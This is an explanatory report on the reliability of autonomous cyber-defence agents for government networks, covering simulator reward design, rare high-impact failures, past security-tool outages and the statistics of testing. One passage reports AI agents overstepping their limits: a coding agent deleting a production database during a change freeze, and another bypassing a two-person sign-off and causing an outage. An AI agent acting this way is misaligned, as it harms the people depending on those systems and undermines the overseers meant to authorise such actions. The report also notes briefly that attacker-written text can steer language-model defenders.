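# Assuring the explainability and reliability of autonomous cyber defence in government networks under rare, high-impact failures

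## How an autonomous cyber-defence agent works

Cyber defence is the work of keeping intruders out of computer networks and limiting the harm when one gets in. An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that does part of this work. It watches a network, then chooses and carries out defensive actions without a human command for each one. It might cut off a laptop, revoke an account or rebuild a server from a clean copy. Interest in such agents comes mostly from the speed of attacks. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Attackers released it the night before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022. Within hours, engineers had analysed it and supplied the signatures that identify it, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

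The field has no agreed definition of autonomous cyber defence. Lohn's team proposes a working definition, based on literature reviews and 23 interviews, in a joint report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The American edition, CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, applies the term to systems that harden machines, manage networks, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them, all "without direct human tasking". Such systems "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" based on what they observe and know. They act only inside the network they defend, never against the attacker's own machines, and only within bounds that people have authorised. Within those bounds, they may take high-stakes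 decisions without prior approval.

The words "safe, proportionate and effective" make the hoped-for result part of the definition, which, read strictly, would exclude an agent that shut down a healthy hospital server. The two centres present autonomous cyber defence as a desirable future capability, and most of the people they consulted thought partial autonomy was a necessary step towards it. A looser test, whether the program itself selects and executes the response, is more useful for classifying existing software.

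### Detection, playbooks and agents

Most machine learning in security fails that test because it stops at detection. A detector labels files or traffic as suspicious and leaves someone else to decide how to respond. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025), a review of 55 papers, excludes intrusion detection for this reason. In reinforcement learning, too, which trains a decision rule by trial and error against a numerical reward, Lohn and colleagues found five times as many security applications in detection as in response.

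A response playbook is a written procedure for acting on a trigger through a fixed series of steps. For example, if the antivirus program reports ransomware on a laptop, the steps might be to isolate the laptop, lock the user's account and open a ticket. Security teams run playbooks on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) distinguish playbooks from agents by who makes the decision. Traditional automation executes actions that people approved in advance, while an agent weighs the context and picks among several permitted responses. An agent may also plan over time. In *Automated Cyber Defence*, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) distinguish single-step responses, chosen only for the next moment, from sequential ones, which may trade a worse position now for a better one later.

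The distinction between orchestration platforms and autonomous agents matters for assurance, though it is not sharp, since the platforms increasingly include some learned analysis and a little autonomous response. A playbook that isolates every flagged laptop will also isolate those flagged by mistake. But a reviewer can read the playbook's rule beforehand and work out when that will happen, whereas a trained agent has no such rule to read.

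### A standard test: CAGE Challenge 2

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is easiest to understand on a concrete network, and researchers have largely settled on a small factory network simulated in CybORG. Entrants had to write a defender for this network in the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) competition. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs the public competition series. According to the TTCP CAGE working group's *Call for Submissions* (2022), the second competition opened on 1 April 2022 and its results came out on 23 July.

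The fullest description is in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* by Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), several of whom built the challenge. The network has thirteen machines in three subnets (sections separated by firewalls). The first subnet contains five ordinary users' computers. The middle one contains three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine. The last contains three operational hosts and the operational server, on which the factory depends. Some papers count eleven machines, which is the total without the defender's machine and User0, the computer on which the attacker has a permanent foothold.

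Starting from User0, the attacker repeatedly discovers machines, scans one for services, exploits a weakness to get in, and escalates its access to root, which gives it full administrative control. Once it has root on the operational server, it can "impact" the server, which disrupts the factory's work. The organisers supplied three attackers, all of which follow fixed rules. B-line is given the layout in advance and takes the shortest path. Meander starts with no information about the network and takes over each subnet before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender leaves a quiet network alone.

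In each time step the defender may take one action:

- **Analyse** inspects a machine and reveals whether the attacker has broken into it.
- **Remove** expels an attacker who has ordinary user access. It fails against root access.
- **Restore** returns a machine to a known clean state and expels even an attacker with root, at the price of interrupting whoever was using the machine.
- **Decoy** sets up a fake service on a machine, on which the attacker wastes its attempts.

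The agent can use eight types of decoy. Two other actions have no target: Monitor, which sweeps the whole network, and Sleep. Kiely and colleagues report 145 possible actions, which is eleven targeted actions on each of thirteen machines plus those two. Lohn's team reports 158, which one more targeted action per machine would explain. The competition's winning entry considered only 36.

### One turn of the loop

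At the start of each turn, the defender receives an observation of 52 numbers, four for each machine. The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a corrected release of the simulator with notes on its behaviour, explains how to decode them. Each group of four marks its machine in one of five ways: no activity, a scan, a break-in during the last turn, an older break-in, or an attempted Remove, whether or not it succeeded. Scans always show up, but most kinds of break-in show up only 95% of the time. The defender therefore cannot see the network's true state and has to act on incomplete evidence about it, which is called partial observability. Outside the simulator the evidence is worse, because alerts may be mistaken and an attacker may plant false ones.

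The agent then applies its policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions. Each of the thirteen machines can have one of five marks, which allows about 1.2 billion combinations, too many for anyone to write out a response to each. A trained agent therefore uses a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights, which takes in the 52 numbers and returns a probability for every available action.

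Next, the action takes effect. The attacker and defender act at the same time, each responding to how things stood before the turn. Suppose the attacker has gained ordinary access to User2 and the defender chooses Remove. If the attacker escalates to root in the same turn, the escalation takes precedence and Remove fails. Restore would have taken precedence over the escalation, but the agent has to choose between the two without knowing whether the attacker is escalating that turn.

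Last comes the reward, a number that grades the turn. In CAGE 2 it is never positive. Kiely and colleagues give a formula which, with shorter symbols, reads

$$R_t = -0.1\,(h_t - 1) - v_t - r_t - 10\,m_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the number of hosts on which the attacker has root at time step $t$, minus one for the attacker's permanent foothold on User0, and $v_t$ is the number of servers on which the attacker has root. The term $r_t$ is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step and 0 otherwise, and $m_t$ is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. According to the Turing Institute's notes, the ten-point penalty recurs in every step until the defender restores the server. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the same four penalties (0.1, 1, 1 and 10).

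*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) explains that the penalty for a Restore represents the disruption to legitimate users. The penalty is one point, whether the agent wipes a clerk's laptop or a healthy operational server. One step of disruption at the operational server carries a ten-point penalty, so a Restore is worthwhile within a single step if it has more than a one in ten chance of preventing that disruption. An agent trained on these penalties therefore has good reason to interrupt healthy machines fairly often. The designers chose these values for a competition, and the agent's priorities come entirely from them.

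### What training maximises

Over a complete run, or episode, the aim of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J(\pi)$ is its overall value. The right-hand part expresses partial observability. The agent cannot see the true state of the network, so it draws its action $a_t$ from probabilities that depend only on the observations $o$ received so far and its own earlier actions. $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss one hundred steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as the same loss now. The competition's scoring leaves out the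 discount and adds up the rewards over 30, 50 or 100 steps.

$\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over everything decided by chance: which exploits succeed, which break-ins go unseen, and which action the policy draws. Training moves the agent towards the maximum of $J$ over many thousands of episodes. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. $J$ has no separate term for the worst episode, so a disaster counts only by as much as it changes the average.

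### Trained policies and language-model agents

The CAGE 2 results show what this training achieved on a small problem. Researchers submitted eighteen agents, and the organisers ran nearly all of them for 1,000 episodes against each attacker at each length. Against Meander over 100 steps, the 95% confidence interval for the average score was −16.8 to −16.4 for the strongest entry and −69.3 to −66.5 for the weakest. Almost all entries left the network alone when the attacker was Sleep. The best results came mostly from hierarchical designs, which train a separate policy against each attacker and add a selector that identifies which attacker is present. This approach depends heavily on entrants having access to the attackers beforehand.

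Kiely and colleagues also found that leading agents with nearly equal scores behaved quite differently. One analysed machines and removed the intruder early, while two others covered the network with decoys. The researchers could compare how often each agent used each type of action, but they cautioned that these counts do not capture how an agent behaves in particular situations. Nobody can read a defence plan from the winning entry's weights, even though its networks had only 20,938 in total, compared with 8.2 million in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players.

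Other agents are built on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a given text. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model becomes an agent when combined with memory, a set of tools, and a loop that runs until the task is done. The model receives its instructions and the latest alerts as text, then writes a plan and a request to use a tool, for example to search the login records or add a firewall rule. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to write its next step.

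A language-model defender follows the same loop, with text as the observation and the model, together with its instructions, memory and tools, as the policy. It doesn't have to be trained on the network it defends, and its aim comes from written instructions instead of a reward formula for that network. *COHORT* (2026), which compares scripted, planning, trained and language-model defenders, credits language models with easing two weaknesses of trained policies, their opacity and their poor transfer between networks. The claim about transfer is plausible, since general knowledge of computers carries over to a new network better than weights fitted to thirteen machines. The claim about opacity is less certain, because the reason a model writes beside its action may not be what produced the action. Text input also gives the attacker a way to influence the model, because the attacker wrote some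 of what it reads.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from the Turing Institute, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency, argue in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that reinforcement learning suits the task because it learns from interaction and does not depend on human assumptions, which adversaries routinely exploit. That is true of the trained policy, but the simulator it trained in is full of human assumptions.

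Neither kind had come close to meeting the full definition by late 2026, and they miss different parts of it. In 2023 CSET and CETaS found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber-defence system. Trained policies have since moved from simulators towards more realistic tests. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme to build self-defending military platforms. As the programme entered its last year, Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter Feb 2025* (2025) reported that several of its concepts were ready to support human defenders. This is the lead contractor's own account, and supporting human defenders is more modest than the programme's stated ambition of "Full Auto" defence. In Sweden, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested agents on CRATE, a cyber range (a practice network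 of working machines) at the country's defence research agency, using a scenario from its defence procurement agency.

Language-model systems are more widely used, but mainly as assistants. Lazer and colleagues cite Microsoft Security Copilot and similar products, which help analysts sort phishing reports, study threats and respond to incidents. Research on agents that handle a whole incident, such as *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), is more recent. Some groups now combine language models with reinforcement learning, as in *Ask the Expert* (2026), where a language model guides a defending agent's training.

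### What is different about a government network

Mistakes have milder consequences in the CAGE 2 factory than in a government network, where nearly every part of the agent's loop is different. Public bodies often run important services on very old systems. Modern monitoring tools may not run on these systems, in which case the agent receives little or no evidence about them. In the simulator, the Restore action takes a single step and relies on a known clean copy. Rebuilding a decades-old benefits system, whose supplier may no longer exist, could take days, and there may be no tested copy to rebuild from.

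Government departments also share services. If a dozen public bodies use one sign-on system and an agent isolates that system during an intrusion at one of them, it also locks out staff at the other eleven. The CAGE 2 reward has no term for this lockout. It counts compromised machines and treats one critical server separately, but it does not record which services depend on which machine.

Some public functions cannot make up for an interruption later, whereas a factory that halts a production line can recover some of its lost output. An emergency dispatch centre cannot answer last night's calls in the morning, and a late welfare payment does harm on the day it fails to arrive. For such functions, wrongful containment (shutting down something that was never compromised) may cause the same outage an attacker would have wanted, and a flat one-point penalty badly understates that harm.

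Authority over government networks is also divided. The CAGE 2 defender is allowed to act on every machine except User0, but in government one department may own the data, an agency may run the application and a contractor may host the servers, each with its own rules about who is allowed to switch off which systems. An agent that works for one of these organisations sees only that organisation's part of the network, but its actions also affect the other parts.

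The later competition scenario, *CAGE Challenge 4*, is somewhat closer to these conditions. It links a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network over the internet, randomly varies the number of machines, and includes continued access to public services among the defender's goals. However, it is set in a military operation. None of the four CAGE scenarios represents a civilian department, so their results apply to one only by analogy.

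## What counts as a rare, high-impact failure

A rare, high-impact failure is a wrong action or omission that is improbable in any one decision but causes a much larger loss than the agent's usual mistakes. An agent that decides every thirty seconds makes just over a million decisions a year, so an error with a one-in-a-million chance per decision can be expected about once a year. If the agent's usual mistakes delay a clerk by twenty minutes, an error that takes the benefits payment system down for a day counts as high-impact.

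An action is wrong, in the sense used here, if another action open to the agent at that moment would have led to a smaller total loss, counting harm from both the attack and the defence. This standard takes into account facts the agent could not have known, so it counts some bad luck as failure. It does so because good reasons for an action do not reduce the harm to people affected by it, such as callers who cannot reach an ambulance.

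Rare, high-impact failures come in four kinds. The first is wrongful containment of a critical service, in which the agent isolates, locks or shuts down something that was never compromised and so stops a service people depend on. The second is a missed or mishandled attack, in which the agent does nothing or responds ineffectively, for example by using Remove against an intruder who already has root access. The third is a single fault that occurs in many organisations at once because they run copies of the same agent or receive the same update. The fourth is an action that, unlike isolating a machine, cannot be reversed, such as wiping a server that has no working backup.

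Agents outside cyber defence have already caused failures of the last kind. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented incidents. In some, a highly autonomous agent did something nobody could undo, and in others it harmed people who had never used it. In one incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes, and the owner learned of it afterwards. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The incidents come from public reports, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

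These kinds of failure overlap because wrongful containment and a missed attack describe the mistake, while repetition and irreversibility describe how far the loss spreads and how long it lasts.

### Borderline cases

Suppose an attacker has root on an ambulance dispatch server and the agent isolates it, which stops dispatch. This is not wrongful containment, since the server was compromised. If blocking a single outbound connection would have stopped the attacker and left dispatch running, the agent mishandled the attack. If every permitted alternative would have done more harm, the agent did not fail, even though calls went unanswered. The weakness is then that the network has no standby server or that the list of permitted actions has no less disruptive option, and retraining the agent would not prevent the next outage.

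Suppose an attacker forges alerts so that a healthy server looks compromised, and the agent isolates it. The decision was reasonable given the evidence, but it is still wrongful containment. A definition that excluded such cases would leave out the failures an attacker can cause most easily.

A failure that is certain to occur, but only under rare conditions, is a borderline case of rarity. For example, an agent might shut down the payments server whenever the year-end run begins, because the traffic looks like data theft. This failure counts as rare because few of the agent's decisions fall on that one night a year, not because the agent's policy is cautious. If the same agent isolates a healthy payroll server on a Sunday and nobody notices, the loss is too small to count as high-impact. The incident is still worth recording as a near miss, because the same flaw would cause a serious failure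 on payday.

### Two outages caused by security tools

Automated security tools have caused very large outages even without a learned policy. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released virus signature file 5958, which misidentified svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows, as a virus. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, traced the error to machines running Windows XP Service Pack 3, which restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. According to a company statement reproduced by Krebs on Security (2010), McAfee released the file at 6 a.m. Pacific time and withdrew it from its corporate download servers within about five hours.

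The cause was a gap in testing. In a notice to corporate customers, quoted in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010), McAfee admitted that it had not tested Service Pack 3 with one version of its own product. In a statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, the company also said that a recent change to its testing environment had let the faulty file through.

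McAfee would not say how many machines were affected, so the number is uncertain. CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* records that the company first put the damage at less than 0.5 per cent of its enterprise accounts. Its chief executive later told analysts that the error had hit more than 100 large corporate customers and several thousand consumers, CIOL reported. Outside guesses ran as high as 300,000 machines. A security specialist told Dark Reading that in Sweden a telephone company had lost 17,000 machines and municipalities another 10,000.

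Recovery was slow because staff had to visit each machine to repair it. Many organisations had distributed the update with McAfee's central management tool, but DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* warned that the tool could not reverse the damage because the broken machines were no longer on the network. McAfee issued a repair program that restored the missing file, with instructions that appear in 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix*. One estimate in IEEE Spectrum was thirty minutes of labour per machine, which comes to 13,500 hours for the 27,000 Swedish machines.

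The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was much larger. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new detection template that defined 21 input fields, although the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule that used the template, in testing and in service, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never checked it. A rule released on 19 July required a particular value in that field, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash Windows. The program that checked rules before release had also assumed 21 inputs, so it missed the error.

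CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company trusted the update because the template had passed a stress test in March, the checker had approved the new rule, and four earlier releases had worked. CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC without a staged rollout and reverted it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it reached more than 8 million Windows systems and sent them into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) measures recovery by the number of sensors online relative to the period before the update. It gives more than 97% by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These figures do not show whether the services on those machines had caught up.

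The McAfee error was a wrongful containment repeated across many organisations. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed without containing anything, so it counts here only as a repeated fault. People wrote both the McAfee signature and the CrowdStrike detection rule, and CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as separate from the sensor's machine-learning models. Neither event is therefore evidence of how often a learned policy will fail.

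An autonomous defence agent could cause losses as large as those from the CrowdStrike failure, since it would have similar power over the machines it protects. A good record would again be weak evidence of reliability, because CrowdStrike's four successful releases never used the 21st field and so did not test it. The repair problem would also recur with any agent that can cut off the connection its operators would use to correct it. Diagnosis would probably be harder. CrowdStrike's engineers could point to 20 inputs where there should have been 21 and fix the number, but a neural network has no such line to correct. The failure may also spread differently. The CrowdStrike file crashed machines in the same way everywhere, whereas copies of a trained policy receive different observations on different networks and would fail together only if something they all observe triggers the failure.

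### Why an average hides these failures

If policy A loses 1 unit in every episode, and policy B loses 10,000 units in one episode out of 10,000 and nothing in the rest, both lose an average of 1 unit per episode. Without discounting, the objective $J$ is therefore the same for both. The median is an even worse guide, because B's median loss is zero, which makes B look like the better policy.

Tail loss, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), separates them. It is the average loss over a stated worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

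$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q(u)\,du$$

Here $L$ is the loss in an episode, and $q(u)$ is the loss a fraction $u$ of the way down a list of episodes ordered from worst to best. For policy B, $q(u)$ is 10,000 while $u$ is below 0.0001 and zero after that. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the worst 0.1%, the integral is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, and dividing by 0.001 gives 1,000. Counting gives the same result. The worst 0.1% of 10,000 episodes is ten episodes, one with a loss of 10,000 and nine with no loss, so their average loss is 1,000.

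| Worst fraction of episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary average) | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 |

The choice of $\alpha$ matters a great deal, and no formula determines it. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses 5%, which would make B's disaster look like a loss of 20. It also defines the measure slightly differently, as the average of all results at or beyond the threshold. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly, but not for policy B, whose threshold at 0.1% is a loss of zero. Every episode meets that threshold, so the average is 1 again. Sorting the episodes and averaging the worst ones is safer. Even then, the sample has to include the disaster, and the 1,000 episodes common in this field probably would not.

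One organisation's tail loss also does not capture the risk of a fault shared with others. Suppose 100 departments each run policy B. If their failures are unrelated, their combined loss averages 100 units per round of episodes, and about 10,500 in the worst 0.1% of rounds. If a single condition triggers all 100 failures together, the overall average is still 100, but the average in the worst 0.1% of rounds rises to 100,000. Each department's own average loss in its worst 0.1% of episodes is 1,000 in both cases, so only a body that monitors all the departments could detect the difference.

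### How the reward prices a failure

A trained agent learns how harmful a failure is only from its reward. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of $c$ for containing a machine and $D$ for a successful attack through it. If containment would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the probability that the machine is compromised exceeds $c/D$. In CAGE 2, the penalties are 1 and 10, which gives the one-in-ten rule again. If the outage's actual harm is 8 on the same scale, the threshold should be 80%. An agent trained with a penalty of 1 will therefore interrupt machines that have a 30% chance of being compromised, and 70% of those machines will be healthy. Where the outage would do more harm than the attack, no probability justifies containment, but the agent cannot learn this from a fixed penalty.

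Raising all the penalties does not solve the problem, because an agent penalised too heavily for containment will wait while the attacker gets through. The penalties have to differ between machines, and the simulators in common use set them crudely. Yawning Titan, which models a network as connected points (nodes), gives a penalty of 1 for restoring a node, a penalty of 10 for isolating one, and a reward of 0.5 for doing nothing. Bates and colleagues call such values arbitrary and found no clear justification for them. They point out that in CAGE 2 the penalty for one Restore equals the penalty for ten steps with the attacker in control of a user's computer. Hicks and colleagues warn that rewards set this way can treat very different events as equal. They add that a simulator without ordinary users may produce agents that defend well but badly disrupt normal traffic.

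Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, tested whether simpler rewards would produce better defenders. They used Yawning Titan with a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. The attacker entered at a fixed point, attacked in 90% of steps and always succeeded. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in some experiments could also place a decoy. The researchers compared three rewards:

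- a sparse positive reward, +1 for each step in which no node is compromised;
- a sparse negative reward, −1 for each step in which every node is compromised;
- a dense reward, −1 for each compromised node at each step.

They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size, set of actions and order of play, and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. To compare agents trained with different rewards, they used a separate score, which the 2026 paper defines as the highest number of compromised nodes at any point in a step. This score also includes break-ins that the defender reverses before the step ends. The average scores on the 50-node network were as follows (lower is better).

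| Who moves first, and the defender's actions | Sparse positive | Sparse negative | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first, no decoys | 0.90 | 19.72 | 7.68 |
| Attacker first, with decoys | 0.90 | 22.84 | 12.53 |
| Defender first, no decoys | 12.68 | 26.48 | 8.30 |
| Defender first, with decoys | 1.36 | 24.33 | 8.42 |

The sparse positive reward did best in three of the four settings. The best possible result when the attacker moves first is 0.90. The sparse reward did worse than the dense reward when the defender moved first without decoys, on networks of 10 nodes or more. In that setting, a step ends with a clean network only if the attacker is idle, so the agent seldom receives the reward it learns from.

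These results cover only security. None of the three rewards penalises disruption, the score does not count it, and the defender could not isolate nodes. The action counts in the 2026 paper show that when the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse positive reward restored a node in all 100 steps of an episode. This counts as perfect defence under the study's measure, although it would be a permanent outage on a working network.

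The 2026 paper extends the comparison to a faster version of CAGE 2, where the sparse positive reward also requires that the attacker has not got beyond the users' subnet. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards give lower-risk policies which use costly actions sparingly. Their use is sparing only in comparison with the policies trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward. Agents with the sparse positive reward restored a machine in 66 of 100 steps, nearly always a user's computer. Agents with the standard reward did so in 86, even though that reward deducts a point each time, and they mostly restored enterprise servers, which no department could work on if they were rebuilt so often.

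The claim of lower risk holds in Yawning Titan but not in this version of CAGE 2. The sparse positive agents had fewer compromised machines on average than the agents trained with the standard reward (1.29 against 1.41), but more in the worst 5% of results (3.11 against 2.02). The attacker also disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode with the sparse positive agents, compared with 0.03 times with the standard-reward agents. When the researchers graded both sets of agents with the standard reward, the sparse positive agents had a better median but a worse mean, a milder version of the pattern in policy B.

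The researchers suggest that more tuning might remove the problem. They also mention, as future work, training agents under a limit on tail loss, which other fields already do. Such a limit would make training account for disasters that an average can obscure, provided those disasters occur in the simulator and the reward penalises them realistically.

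## Why testing alone cannot show that a failure is rare enough

Suppose a department wants to know that its agent will cause a serious failure in at most one episode in 10,000, so it runs the agent many times and counts the failures. If the agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Policy B, with its one disaster in 10,000 episodes, would get through a test of 1,000 episodes without a failure about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$. Seeing no failures in a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

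A clean test does rule out large values of $p$, because an agent that failed often would almost certainly have failed at least once. At 95% confidence, the upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A thousand clean episodes give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes, or about 47,000 episodes if the test plan allows for one failure.

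The 95% confidence level means that if the agent's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, only one test campaign in twenty would show no failures. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on what the department knew before testing.

One failure in 10,000 episodes may also be far too many. If an agent decides every thirty seconds, an episode of 100 steps covers fifty minutes, and a year contains about 10,500 episodes. The department would expect about one serious failure a year. To support a claim of one failure a century, it would need about three million episodes without a failure. A simulator that runs an episode in one second would finish them in five weeks on a single processor. A cyber range running at normal speed would need 285 years, or nearly three years with a hundred copies running in parallel.

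The bound applies only to the policy that was tested, so the count of test runs must restart whenever the agent is retrained. It also holds only if conditions occur as often in testing as they will in service. Thirty thousand runs against the same scripted attackers on the same thirteen machines sample many chance events but only one network. A real attacker who chooses the conditions also violates the assumption that runs are independent.

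Testers must also recognise every failure. A simulator records which machines were compromised, so wrongful containment is easy to spot. A mishandled attack is harder to spot, because the tester has to rerun the episode with other actions to see whether any would have led to smaller losses.

### The 1993 arguments

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained a cyber-defence agent. Civil aviation asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a requirement that Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled as the trigger for their best-known paper. In that paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after watching a program run for $t_0$ hours without failure. If failures arrive at a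 constant rate and the test is representative of use, the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of surviving another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion. Prior knowledge can shorten the wait, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that knowledge. If the target is a million hours and the program is tested for only 1,000, the observer must already believe before testing that it can run for roughly a million hours without failing.

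Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testing exposes the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from one command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault of any severity. This risk is greater for a neural network, because retraining to correct one mistake can change the agent's behaviour in unrelated situations.

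Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion from the $(1-p)^n$ formula in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Their calculation assumes that $p$ is the same for every input, and they note that a varying $p$ would require even more testing.

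Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that a system meets the same target takes 1.14 million years when it receives ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years when it receives one a day. They set this case aside because flight controls are fast. A defence agent that acts twice a minute falls between these two rates, and a simulator can run it much faster than real time.

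Whether testing can be enough depends as much on the target failure rate as on the speed of testing. In the NASA paper, "ultrareliability" means a failure rate below one in ten million per hour. One serious failure a century is about one in a million per hour, which falls in the paper's "moderate" range. The 1993 arguments therefore do not rule out using a fast simulator to show that a defence agent meets such a target, but they do rule out showing it from a few thousand episodes or a few months of trouble-free service.

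Practice since then reflects both sides. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

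### Few machines are compromised

Rarity causes a different problem for wrongful containment, because healthy machines vastly outnumber compromised ones. Take a million host-days, which is about 2,700 machines watched for a year, and suppose that ten of them involve a real compromise. The agent isolates a machine whenever its detector raises an alarm. The detector catches 99% of compromises and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy host-days. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an isolated machine was compromised:

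$$P(\text{compromised}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.00001\times 0.99}{0.00001\times 0.99 + 0.99999\times 0.001} \approx 0.0098$$

The agent correctly isolates about 10 machines and wrongly isolates about 1,000, or nearly three healthy machines every day. Someone who knew only that the detector was "99% accurate" would expect far fewer wrong isolations.

This is the base-rate fallacy, which Axelsson (2000) brought into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example was a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to ignore all alarms at that rate. Ignoring alarms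 has its own dangers, but it leaves healthy machines running, whereas an agent that acts on every alarm takes them offline.

The 1% result falls well short of the one-in-ten threshold implied by the CAGE 2 penalties. Where an outage is harmful enough to put the threshold at 80%, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 2.5 per million host-days. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 1.2 million healthy host-days without a false alarm. The same department could collect that many in fourteen months by recording the agent's proposed actions without carrying them out. It would then have to confirm that the machines were healthy. Host-days on one network are also far from independent, since a single faulty update can affect every machine on the same morning.

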